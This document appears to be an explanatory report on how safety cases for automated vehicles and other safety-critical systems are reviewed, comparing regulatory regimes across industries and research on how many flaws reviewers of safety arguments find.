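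China belongs only to the GTR agreement, but has quickly made binding rules of its own. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In January, China's representative told the UN drafters that the national rules were based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

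In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Secretary of State must also issue a statement of safety principles, which has to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for better road safety in Great Britain overall.

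The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, including what evidence a company must submit and how officials examine it. It provides for a public register of authorisations and regular government reports on how authorised vehicles perform. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government has aimed to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

### The United States and AV STEP

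In the United States, a manufacturer can generally put an automated vehicle on public roads without NHTSA's approval if the vehicle meets federal standards and state and local laws. The federal standards contain no performance requirements specifically for automated driving.

NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (January 2025) proposes a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which "an independent entity with specialized experience and expertise" would assess each applicant's safety case. The assessment would cover technical, organisational and operational questions, a much wider scope than UL 4600 gives its independent assessor. NHTSA would review the application and set terms for taking part. It also proposes to publish much of the application and of the participant's later reports, because the public has too little information about automated vehicles on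 American roads, and companies filter much of the information that is available.

NHTSA's acceptance would mean that a company had shown it followed well-documented engineering processes and had the resources to deal with safety concerns. It would not be an assurance of safety, and NHTSA acknowledged that current testing methods cannot conclusively determine whether an automated driving system is safe.

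AV STEP would appeal most to companies that need an exemption from federal standards, perhaps for a vehicle without mirrors, because it would offer them a tailored route to one. A company whose vehicle already met the standards could stay out of the programme and avoid the independent assessment.

AV STEP remains a proposal. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA pursued regulatory relief for manufacturers, among other things, in the first half of 2026. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the GTR into its own regulations, though the text may still influence what American regulators expect of a safety case.

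NHTSA's request for comments on the draft GTR revived the dispute over outside review. Consumer Reports warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if the manufacturer alone decided whether a vehicle was safe enough. It suggested that NHTSA direct the evaluation or require independent experts to verify and validate the system.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the UN's adoption of the GTR, but it opposes American rules that would conflict with self-certification. It argues that regulating a company's internal processes depends on the judgement of the people involved, and that "third-party review does not resolve this subjectivity". It also doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess these systems across the full range of complex driving conditions.

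The Alliance is right that an outside assessor still relies on judgement. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether the shuttle needs more tests with animals. But this doesn't address Consumer Reports' main concern, that the company selling the vehicle would be the only one judging it. The objection about technical capacity is stronger, because many of the people who understand these systems best work for the companies that build them.

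### The rules compared

The AV STEP row describes the proposal, and the UN rows describe instruments that do not yet bind manufacturers.

| Rule | Who reviews | What they review | Must a reviewer be external? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | A person the company chooses | Evidence that the risk from performance limits is acceptable | No | Nothing required |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A person the company chooses, subject to ISO 26262's levels where both apply | The assurance argument for the AI system, before release and in operation | No | Nothing required |
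| ISO/TS 5083 | A person the company chooses | Design, verification and validation of the automated driving system | No | Nothing required |
| UL 4600 | The development team and an independent assessor | The team judges technical substance; the assessor mainly audits completeness and traceability | No | Nothing required |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The type-approval authority or its technical service | The safety management system and safety case, with confirmatory tests | Yes | Manufacturers report safety events to authorities, not directly to the public |
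| GTR No. 26 | An assessor, depending on the country | The same | Depends on national rules | Depends on national rules |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The type-approval authority or its technical service | The safety management system, safety concept and simulation tools, with tests | Yes | Manufacturers report to authorities, not directly to the public |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The Secretary of State | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Yes | A register of authorisations and government reports on performance |
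| US AV STEP proposal | An independent entity, then NHTSA | The safety case and conformance to industry standards | Yes | Much of the application and later reports |

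## How do railways, aviation, defence and other industries arrange independent review?

ISO 26262's review rules are adapted from those in IEC 61508, and railways, mines and chemical plants have adapted the same rules differently. Civil aviation and nuclear power developed their own. In most of these industries the company picks at least one of the reviewers, as a carmaker does, but in several an outside authority can refuse the product afterwards.

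### IEC 61508: a person, a department or an organisation

Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1 requires a functional safety assessment much like the one in ISO 26262. IEC (1997), the final draft of the first edition, gives the assessors access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant information and equipment. They must consider every phase of the system's life and carry out an assessment before the hazards are present, for example before a chemical plant starts up. Both the assessors and the managers responsible for the work approve the assessment plan, so neither side can set the scope alone. The assessors then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

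| SIL | Consequence of a failure | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor injury | A person |
| 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | A person or a department |
| 3 | Several deaths | A department or an organisation |
| 4 | Very many deaths | An organisation |

The first two columns are separate scales with the same minimum at each step. The SIL scale applies while engineers build the system and write its software. The consequence scale applies to earlier work, such as the hazard analysis, and to installation, operation and later changes.

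At the two middle steps, the more independent option fits better if the company has little experience with similar designs, or if the design or technology is complex or new. A neural network that recognises pedestrians would meet most of these conditions, so a SIL 3 function that relied on one would normally need an independent organisation to assess it. The draft only "highly recommends" these minimums, and a company that doesn't meet one should record why. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the table from the 2010 edition, where the label is "minimum required".

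In a note to clause 8, IEC accepts a company's own internal body as an "independent organisation" if it has the right skills and its management and resources are separate from those of the main developers. According to the same note, a company without such a body may have to hire outsiders even where the standard requires only an independent person or department.

The American mining guidance in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) defines a "third party" as a division, subsidiary or other organisation with separate management and resources. A sister company could therefore assess a mining machine's SIL 3 shutdown system. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the guidance highly recommends a follow-up assessment every year by someone as independent as the first assessor. Assessors are also expected to classify each shortcoming as missing, insufficient or inappropriate evidence,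 so developers learn more than they would from a bare rejection.

Companies often discover too late that their assessor is not independent enough, according to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026). By then the assessor may already be working inside the project team. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the mistake is easy to make when a company moves from SIL 2 to SIL 3 and keeps its old arrangements.

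The standard sets no minimum effort. In the process industries, where the related standard IEC 61511 applies, the plant's owner must make sure that assessments take place. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains that an assessor should ask whether the safety requirements are complete and sufficient, as well as whether the system meets them. Lundteigen's Norwegian university text *Functional Safety* (2026), however, describes a typical assessment as a few days' preparation by one or two people and a visit of one or two days. The assessors spot-check the main documents and interview staff, often with a checklist. They have enough time to find a missing analysis, but probably not to redo a doubtful one.

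The draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), puts the rules on independence in a binding annex, with separate tables for verification, validation, and audit and assessment. The rules would then also cover some of the testing, which ISO 26262 leaves to the developers. The draft also mentions the safety case as one way to show conformity. According to Genorma, the changes include more detailed requirements on competence, and voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026.

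### Railways

European railways have two overlapping kinds of review, one for signalling equipment and one for changes to the railway.

EN 50129, the standard for electronic signalling systems, requires an explicit safety case with a fixed structure. The supplier defines the system, reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety, lists any related safety cases, and draws a conclusion. Listing related cases lets a supplier write one case for a generic product, such as a train detector, and reuse it in the case for each line that installs the product.

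An independent safety assessor examines the safety case before the railway accepts the system. The 2003 edition of EN 50129 allowed the assessor to work for the supplier or the customer if the safety authority agreed. The authority had to authorise an in-house assessor, who had to be completely independent of the project team and report directly to the authority. An in-house reviewer under ISO 26262 does not report to anyone outside the company.

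The second kind of review comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which covers technical, operational and organisational changes. The company proposing the change, called the proposer, is usually a train operator, an infrastructure manager or a manufacturer. If the change affects safety and no national rule determines whether it is "significant", the proposer decides. The regulation lists six criteria for this decision, including the worst credible result of a failure, novelty, complexity and how easily the railway could reverse the change. Under one criterion, the proposer considers recent smaller changes together, so that it cannot avoid review by splitting a large project into minor ones.

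Suppose an operator wants to fit its trains with a camera and a neural network that detect people on the track. The change is new and complex, so the operator should classify it as significant and appoint an assessment body as early as possible. The body studies the change, assesses how the operator managed safety and quality, and reports on whether the risk management process and its results are suitable. If the operator decided that the change was not significant, it would only have to keep documents justifying that decision, and no assessment body would examine the change under the Regulation.

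The assessment body can be an organisation or an individual, inside or outside the company. Unlike a reviewer under ISO 26262, it normally needs an outside credential, either accreditation by a national accreditation body or recognition by another national body. In some cases, recognition lasts at most five years at a time. The recognising body must check periodically that the assessment body still meets the criteria, and can suspend or withdraw the recognition. The national safety authority may act as the assessment body in some cases if it can show that this work is independent of its other functions.

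The European Union Agency for Railways says the aim is for independent assessments to be of similar quality across the EU, so that one country can rely on an assessment from another. If nobody abroad needs to rely on an assessment, the proposer and the national safety authority can agree to relax some of the criteria, but not those on competence, independence and impartiality.

The proposer, not the assessment body, decides whether the change goes ahead. It gives "safety acceptance" based on the assessment body's report, and may disagree with parts of the report if it documents why. Where a new vehicle or signalling system also needs official authorisation, an authority can still refuse to grant it.

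### UK defence

Britain's Ministry of Defence had no statutory safety regulator for its equipment in 1991, when Interim Defence Standard 00-56 introduced the ISA under the title "independent safety auditor". Froome and his co-author took the idea from nuclear power. The state electricity company had a health and safety department, independent of operations up to board level, that scrutinised safety and dealt with the nuclear regulator. Froome and his co-author wanted the ISA to provide similar scrutiny and do some of a regulator's work.

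They expected the contractor to appoint the ISA, because the ministry then had legal immunity and largely left safety to its contractors. The ministry later lost that immunity. By 2005 its own project teams usually hired the ISA, although a contractor sometimes did.

The ISA could not veto a project, but according to Froome it had a right and a duty to raise significant concerns, even outside the agreed scope of work, and to take unresolved ones to the safety authorities. A contractor could refuse an ISA from a rival company, but could not withhold failure data by arguing that analysing it was not part of an audit. The ISA could also repeat important work by a different method, such as by building a separate model of the software's reliability.

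Under this arrangement, an ISA might hesitate to pursue a problem if the project team resented the review, and the team might keep a poor ISA for fear of appearing to interfere. Froome proposed that the team judge the ISA by how much of the safety argument the review had covered. The ministry has reissued the standard several times since, so a project should check the current issue and the contract for the ISA's present duties.

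ISAs also have to deal with reviews that others have already done. Suppliers often offer a certificate so that the ISA does not have to re-examine all the evidence behind a component. The ISA Working Group's *Assessment of Safety-Related Compliance Claims (SRCC)* (2014) warns that the document offered could be anything from a data sheet or an informal letter to a formally accredited certificate. It advises ISAs to write down what they will accept before they look at any claim, which makes it harder to relax the criteria for a convenient one.

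Suppose the supplier of a radar for an army vehicle offers a certificate. The ISA should check that the certificate is genuine and current, that it covers this model, this use and these temperatures, and that the issuer was competent and independent of the designer. If the army later puts the radar in a different vehicle, the ISA must evaluate the certificate again. An ISA who lacks the expertise to judge the radar directly can insist on a certificate from an accredited issuer. The guidance covers only the claim, not the evidence supporting it, so an ISA who follows it perfectly could still accept a certificate based on poor tests.

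Carmakers would find this advice useful because they also rely on suppliers' assessments of cameras and processors. Froome reported that some carmakers voluntarily hired ISAs in 2005 because they saw the review as protection.

### Civil aviation

Civil aviation makes independence part of routine software checks. DO-178C, which American and European authorities accept for airborne software, sets objectives for each software level. The level depends on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. For some objectives, someone other than the item's developer has to do the checking, though a tool can do part of it.

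| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

At DO-178C Levels A and B, for example, someone other than the programmer must confirm that the source code meets its detailed requirements. At Levels C and D, the only objectives that require independence concern quality assurance, meaning checks that the team followed its plans and standards. The independent checker must be a different person from the one who did the work, but can be in the same department. Quality assurance staff must also have the authority to ensure that the problems they find are corrected.

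The aviation authority then decides whether the applicant has complied, but it does not have enough engineers to examine everything. American law therefore lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate some of this work. It can authorise individual engineers, who may be consultants or company employees, to approve data or find that a design complies with the rules. Under Organization Designation Authorization, it can also authorise a company to run a unit of its own employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf.

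In aviation, some employees act for the FAA but are paid by the aircraft manufacturer. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires the FAA to approve these employees individually and prohibits companies from interfering with their work. The FAA can still make any finding itself instead of delegating it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) achieves a similar result by approving the manufacturer's design organisation, which must have its own engineers check each demonstration of compliance independently of the people who prepared it. EASA then decides how much to examine directly, based on the risk and how novel the design is.

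Much of the approval process for aircraft software works without an explicit safety case. The applicant agrees a plan with the authority, meets the objectives in DO-178C and submits a summary with supporting records. System engineers separately analyse how failures could endanger the aircraft. The applicant does not have to explain why meeting 71 objectives makes the software safe enough, because the committee that wrote DO-178C made that judgement when it chose them.

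Reviewers therefore have a fixed list to check, and two reviewers are more likely to agree. A fixed list works less well for new technology. If the objectives depend on engineers being able to trace each line of code to a written requirement, they fit a neural network poorly, and the project may have no document from which a reviewer could tell that the reasoning no longer holds. Other standards set goals and leave the method open. Froome says that these standards, such as SW01, the British standard for air traffic software, need considerably more interpretation, much of which falls to the assessor.

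### Nuclear power and medical devices

A British nuclear operator writes a safety case, and members of its own staff who are independent of the writers assess it. The operator must also consult a nuclear safety committee on important matters. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which recovers most of its costs from the industry, can then examine the case and refuse permission to proceed. For safety systems that use computers, ONR expects evidence of a high-quality development process and, separately, independent checks on the finished product. These checks resemble what IEEE 1012 calls technical independence, which ISO 26262 does not require.

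Review of medical devices relies more on outside organisations. In the EU, most devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, but cannot legally sell the device without the certificate. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality management system and the technical documentation for its devices, sometimes for only a sample of them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews higher-risk devices itself, and manufacturers' fees partly fund this work. It does not ask for an explicit safety case for most devices, but has recommended one for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body.

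### Machinery that learns

Factory machinery has had lighter rules. The 61508 Association noted in 2019 that the two main standards for machine safety, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, did not explicitly require a functional safety assessment. Manufacturers can also certify most machines themselves.

From 20 January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will require a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. If a machine has such a system built in, the requirement covers only that system. Manufacturers of many other high-risk machines can avoid outside assessment by following the official European standards, but they will not have that option for these machine-learning systems.

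The makers of a driverless warehouse truck with a pedestrian detector like SMIRK's may therefore need an outside assessment that ISO 26262 would not require for the same detector in a car. Whether they do depends partly on what "self-evolving" means. A network that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but one that its developers stop training before sale may not.

### How automotive practice compares

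The table shows the usual arrangement in each industry. The defence row describes practice in 2005.

| Industry and rule | Who appoints the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer examines | Who may refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, ISO 26262 | The company | The company | Key documents, the process and the product | The company |
| General industry, IEC 61508 | The manufacturer or plant owner | The same | All phases of the system's life, often by sampling | The manufacturer or owner |
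| Rail signalling, EN 50129 | The supplier or railway, sometimes with the safety authority's agreement | The supplier or railway | The safety case | The railway or safety authority |
| Rail changes, Regulation 402/2013 | The proposer, unless the law designates a body | Usually the proposer | The risk management process and its results | The proposer, and an authority if the change needs authorisation |
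| UK defence, Standard 00-56 | Usually the ministry's project team | The project | The safety case, with extra analysis | The project leader |
| US civil aviation, DO-178C | The FAA, or the company with FAA approval | Taxpayers for FAA staff, the company for its own | Compliance with the objectives | The FAA |
| UK nuclear power | The operator for the internal review; the law gives the regulator its role | Mostly the operator | The safety case | The operator or the regulator |
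| EU medical devices | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The quality system and technical documentation | The notified body |
| EU self-evolving machinery | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The design or the quality system | The notified body |

ISO 26262 is weakest at resolving disagreements between the reviewer and the company. A reviewer who thinks the pedestrian brake is unsafe can recommend rejection, but the standard gives no outside authority the power to act on that recommendation. In some countries, vehicle approval law can provide that power, as the UN and EU rules on automated driving do. Rail assessment bodies also need accreditation or recognition, but ISO 26262 has no equivalent requirement, so the carmaker alone decides whether its reviewer is competent.

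IEC 61508 requires an independent organisation at SIL 4, whereas ISO 26262 does not require one even at ASIL D. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because IEC 61508 accepts an internal body with separate management and resources, which is close to what ISO 26262 requires at level I3. A carmaker's central safety department could probably satisfy both standards.

The automotive rules are stronger in other respects. ISO 26262 requires a safety case, which gives the reviewer a stated argument to challenge, and aviation reviewers often lack one. It also requires I3 for the review of the hazard analysis at every ASIL, whereas the IEC draft allows an independent person to assess that analysis if the worst consequence is a minor injury.

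The industries differ even more in how they treat changes. If a carmaker adapts an existing brake for a new model and the project is at ASIL D, someone outside the team's department has to review its analysis of what the change affects. A rail proposer that decides a change is not significant only has to file its reasons.

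## How are safety arguments reviewed, and how many flaws do reviewers find?

The standards in the previous sections require someone to review a safety case, but most of them give little guidance on how to judge its argument. Engineers and researchers have published procedures that partly fill this gap. Broadly, the reviewer works out what the argument is, checks its structure, judges each step, examines the evidence and then looks for reasons the conclusion could still be false.

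There is far less evidence on how many flaws reviewers find. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues give a rare count in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). Two of them separately read three real safety cases and flagged 45 errors of reasoning between them, but only 8 were on both lists.

### Recovering the argument and checking its structure

SCSC recommends a procedure for reviewing safety arguments that is derived from Tim Kelly's work at the University of York. It has four steps, each harder than the one before, and an audit of the evidence.

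The reviewer starts by identifying the claims, assumptions and evidence. This should be quick if the argument has a clear diagram. If it doesn't, the reviewer has to do what SCSC calls "industrial archaeology", and the first rounds of comments may deal only with presentation.

The reviewer then checks the argument's structure for unsupported claims, evidence with no obvious purpose, and circular reasoning. Software can do some of these checks.

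Third, reviewers ask whether the argument is explained fully enough to judge. Suppose the team behind the pedestrian brake had written only that the network passed its tests, so the brake is safe. That might be a bad argument, or a good one with most of the steps left out. SCSC advises reviewers to stop and ask for the missing steps, because there is little point in criticising an argument they don't yet understand.

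The reviewer only then asks whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion. SCSC lists six things to consider, and the questions about the brake are examples.

| What to consider | A question about the pedestrian brake |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the evidence deal with ghost braking as well as missed pedestrians? |
| Dependency | Do the image tests and the driving scenarios rely on the same simulator, so that one flaw could spoil both? |
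| Definition | Is the claim so narrow (one upright pedestrian, clear daylight, no other traffic) that it is of little use? |
| Directness | Are there test results for the brake itself, or only records of a good development process? |
| Relevance | Did the team test this version of the network or an earlier one? |
| Robustness | Does the network meet its targets comfortably or only just? |

SCSC also asks reviewers to be specific. An author can do more with "lack of coverage" than with "insufficient argument".

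### Judging one step at a time

A large argument is hard to judge as a whole. Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, recommend breaking it into the smallest possible pieces, each with one conclusion, the premises that support it, and a statement of the reasoning that connects them. For each piece, the reviewer asks four questions:

1. Have the authors stated every part properly and defined any unclear terms?
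2. Are the premises believable and relevant?
3. Is the reasoning relevant and consistent with current knowledge?
4. Do the premises and reasoning give as much confidence in the conclusion as the situation requires?

One example is the claim that the brake's network reliably recognises pedestrians within 50 m. The premise is that it missed only 0.31% of them in internal tests. This figure is clearly relevant, and a reviewer can confirm it in the test report. The weak point is the reasoning that results on test images show how the network will perform in use, because this depends on how closely those images resemble the ones the camera will capture on the road.

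Authors often leave out their reasoning, and Holloway and Wasson think that writing it down makes a bad argument harder to hide. They give the example of arguing that Joe must be an excellent baseball player because he plays on an excellent team. The argument sounds plausible until someone has to state the rule behind it, that every member of an excellent team is excellent. Holloway and Wasson consider irrelevant reasoning probably fatal to an argument, whereas they consider an irrelevant premise mostly harmless.

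A premise often has its own supporting argument lower down. The reviewer assumes such a premise is true and judges only the current step. After judging every step, the reviewer combines the results. If a lower step has failed, its conclusion can no longer serve as a premise, and the reviewer goes back to every step that relied on it. In the brake example, a mistake in the original hazard analysis would affect all five sub-claims.

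The fourth question can't be answered until someone decides how much confidence is enough. Holloway and Wasson imagine a man who picks a whole number from 1 to 20, and ask whether we should believe it is less than 12. If he picks at random, the chance is 11 in 20, or 55%. That would satisfy an American civil court, where the standard is "more likely than not", but not a criminal court. An ASIL indicates how serious the hazard is, but it does not directly set the confidence needed at each step of the argument.

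Holloway and Wasson say their method is ready for a trial, but they don't claim that anyone has used it on a real project. They chose questions over a list of criteria because they suspect criteria encourage a checklist mentality, though they admit they have no evidence for this.

### Auditing the evidence and searching for defeaters

A reviewer also has to look at the evidence. If the safety argument includes the claim that every entry in the hazard log is closed, SCSC expects the reviewer to open the log and check. The reviewer should also ask who produced each piece of evidence, whether competent people reviewed it, and whether the team can trust the tools it used. A test report full of small mistakes deserves less trust, even if none of them affects the result.

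The reviewer then searches for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step of the argument or undercut its evidence. One of the two ways SCSC describes to challenge an argument is a rebuttal, in which the reviewer has evidence that a claim is false. For the brake, this evidence could be a log in which the network missed far more pedestrians than reported.

Undercutting accepts the premise but disputes the inference drawn from it. In SCSC's example, a driver doing 80 mph seems to be breaking the speed limit, but the road turns out to be private. For the brake, a reviewer might accept the 0.31% figure but point out that "clear daylight" includes a low winter sun shining straight into the camera. If the test images contained no such scenes, the figure would provide little evidence about them.

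The hardest part of a review is thinking of ways the conclusion could be false that the argument does not mention. SCSC says this takes extensive knowledge of the field. A determined critic can always find another such way, so SCSC tells reviewers to use judgement and not to demand certainty. Holloway and Wasson suggest returning the argument to its author if the reviewer can think of a sufficiently believable defeater.

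### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a method from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the people who write a safety case do part of the search for flaws themselves. They write defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) into the argument, then either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cars in which one large neural network turns camera images into steering.

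The method also limits authors to five kinds of step: making an abstract claim more concrete, replacing a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, splitting it into parts, calculating a result, and connecting a claim to evidence. Authors can attach a "side claim" to a step to explain why it is valid. For example, if the brake's developers split their top claim into missed pedestrians and ghost braking, they would need a side claim that no other hazard matters. A reviewer can then challenge that assumption without first having to notice that it was left out.

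The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. This is hard to achieve for a self-driving car. Chen and colleagues point out that such a car meets too many situations to test them all, and that many of the safety arguments are statistical.

They also list several weaknesses of Assurance 2.0. It has no standard way to break down a claim so that nothing is missed, and its users still have trouble measuring confidence and handling defeaters in practice. Confirmation bias also remains a problem, because authors who choose their own defeaters may unintentionally choose ones they can answer. A reviewer can guard against this by writing a separate list of doubts before reading the authors' list.

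### Two reviewers and three real safety cases

Greenwell and colleagues, from the University of Virginia and NASA, wanted to know whether reasoning errors are common in real safety arguments. They found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that people without expertise in the field could follow.

One argument supported a plan by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. Another concerned a store for radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, and included the claim that the formation would be stable enough for at least ten million years. The third was a preliminary study of how to argue that all of EUROCONTROL's airspace is safe.

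Two members of the team read each case independently, marked any reasoning they thought was faulty and noted why. They then compared notes and agreed on which comments described real fallacies. They judged only the form of the argument, not whether the system was safe.

| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Flagged by both | Distinct fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | Nine pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
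| Waste store | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | Two pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The waste store has only two distinct fallacies because the reviewers later agreed that one of A's three was sound reasoning after all.

Both reviewers found the case for the waste store the most convincing. The three cases had different subjects and authors, so this result can't show that plain text leads to better arguments than diagrams. The two airspace cases were also preliminary.

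The most common problem in the aircraft separation case, with 16 of the 29 fallacies, was evidence that did not support the claim above it. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Three of its four premises were only that someone had specified various aspects of the training, but a completely specified course can still teach the wrong things.

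In the whole-airspace case, both reviewers objected to the inference that the airspace is safe because each region is safe. The argument did not cover what happens between regions, such as when one controller hands an aircraft over to another. A carmaker would make the same mistake if it showed that the camera, radar and brakes each work, but never checked how they work together.

The reviewers often disagreed. In the aircraft separation case, each flagged two passages as ambiguous, but not the same two. Reviewer A also found four hasty generalisations and three wrong conclusions, while Reviewer B found none. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A noticed a wider variety of fallacies because A had more experience with logic.

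Greenwell and colleagues drew up a list of 33 fallacies in eight groups to help reviewers without that background. One is arguing from ignorance, as when a team concludes that there are no other hazards because nobody has found any, but can't show that it searched thoroughly. The researchers planned controlled trials with students and engineers to test whether the list makes reviewers more accurate.

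### How many flaws did both reviewers miss?

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate roughly how many flaws both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in the next catch are marked. Greenwell and colleagues did not make such an estimate, so the calculations below are new and use only their tallies.

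In the aircraft separation case, reviewer A found 4 of the 18 flaws on B's list, or 22%. If A was equally good at finding all the other flaws, then A's 15 flags are about 22% of the total:

15 × 18 / 4 = 67.5, or about 68

The two reviewers together found 29 of an estimated 68 flaws, so they missed more than half. The same calculation for the whole-airspace case gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 flaws, of which they found 14. The calculation can't be done for the waste store because it would require dividing by zero.

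The estimate of 68 depends heavily on how one treats repeated flaws. One faulty inference recurs in the aircraft separation case and accounts for 15 of the 29 flaws. Reviewer B marked all 15 instances, while Reviewer A marked the first few and then stopped, which made the overlap between the reviewers much smaller.

| Treatment of the repeated inference | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Both | Found in total | Estimated total |
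|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the reviewers marked it | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 | 68 |
| As if A had marked every repeat | 26 | 18 | 15 | 29 | 31 |
| As a single flaw | 12 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 48 |

The reviewers may therefore have found nearly all the flaws or less than a third of them.

All four flaws that both reviewers flagged were of one type, and the tallies imply that they were instances of the same repeated inference. Apart from that inference, A flagged 11 flaws and B flagged 3, with none in common. The overlap is therefore almost no evidence of how likely either reviewer was to spot other kinds of flaw.

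The method also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the reviewers find them independently. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, and too high if they look for different things, as a logician and a less experienced colleague might.

Even a perfect count of fallacies would not measure danger. The flight crew training, for example, may have been excellent even though the reasons given for believing so were poor. An argument with no fallacies can also rest on a false test result.

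The study shows fairly clearly that one reviewer was not enough. In the aircraft separation case, B listed 18 flaws but left out 11 that A found, and A left out 14 that B found. Most of those 14 were repeats of the inference that A already knew about, but three were new.

### What a computer can and cannot check

Some researchers want engineers to write safety arguments in formal logic so that a program could do part of the review by checking whether each conclusion follows from its premises. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers that proposed versions of this and found that none offered substantial evidence of a benefit.

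A program can find formal fallacies, which are errors that remain visible if one replaces every term in the argument with a meaningless symbol. Examples are a conclusion that appears among its premises and two premises that contradict each other. A program cannot find errors that depend on what the words mean. Graydon demonstrates this with a few lines of code. Given the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, the program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river.

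The safety argument for the pedestrian brake could have the same problem. "Pedestrian" might mean a simulated upright figure in a test report but anyone on foot, including a child bending down, in the carmaker's top claim. A program would pass the argument if the same symbol represented both meanings.

Graydon then examined the seven kinds of fallacy that Greenwell and colleagues had found. None is strictly formal, and it is unclear whether formal logic would have helped with any of them. In 16 cases, for example, the evidence did not support the claim. An author could enter a rule stating that it did, and the program would apply the rule without being able to detect that it was false. One of the 20 papers had even cited the 2006 study as evidence that safety arguments need formal checking, though such checking would miss the errors reported in that study.

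Rushby makes the best case for using formal logic. He argues that if programs checked the parts of an argument that suit formal logic, expert reviewers could spend their time on the parts that need judgement. Theorem provers have found subtle errors in his proofs, so he has some reason to expect similar errors in safety cases. But he calls the benefit a hypothesis and asks for experiments to test it.

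Graydon replies that experts can't review only the informal parts, because some premises look wrong only in the context of the argument. For example, an engineer may correctly measure how long a program takes to run without interruption, but this is the wrong measurement if other tasks will interrupt the program in the real system. Fewer people can read an argument written in formal logic, and those who can't may include managers, mechanical engineers and even safety assessors. Data on how often human reviewers miss formal fallacies would make these drawbacks easier to weigh, but Graydon found none.

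### What practitioners say

For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine people who had worked on safety-critical systems for 6 to 25 years. Two were assessors at an American federal agency that certifies products, and the others were developers, safety analysts and researchers.

Seven of the nine said that the clear structure of a safety case helps developers and assessors communicate. One assessor explained that this structure lets the agency point to the exact problem, so manufacturers understand more easily what the regulator wants. The other assessor wanted to see logically divided claims, a defensible argument and evidence that fits the argument.

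The participants rated seven difficulties and gave the highest score to the size of safety cases, which makes them hard to navigate and understand. They also said that safety cases are hard to update when the software changes. A reviewer may therefore be reading an argument about an earlier version. Some worried that manufacturers have so much freedom in writing the argument that they can overlook or leave out a hazard.

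Seven participants recommended bringing more people into the safety analysis, including outside reviewers. One developer particularly wanted people who don't write software. This fits the 2006 study, in which two readers with different backgrounds noticed different things. But Cheng and colleagues recruited only nine of the 45 people they asked, and they collected opinions rather than counting the flaws that reviewers found or missed.

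*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six published safety and assurance cases, which have 370 elements on average. One covers the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. It contains 146 claims, 70 items of evidence and 105 defeaters, and it marks nine remaining doubts. The defeaters are a useful record of what worried the people who wrote the case, but they also give a reviewer 105 more elements to check.

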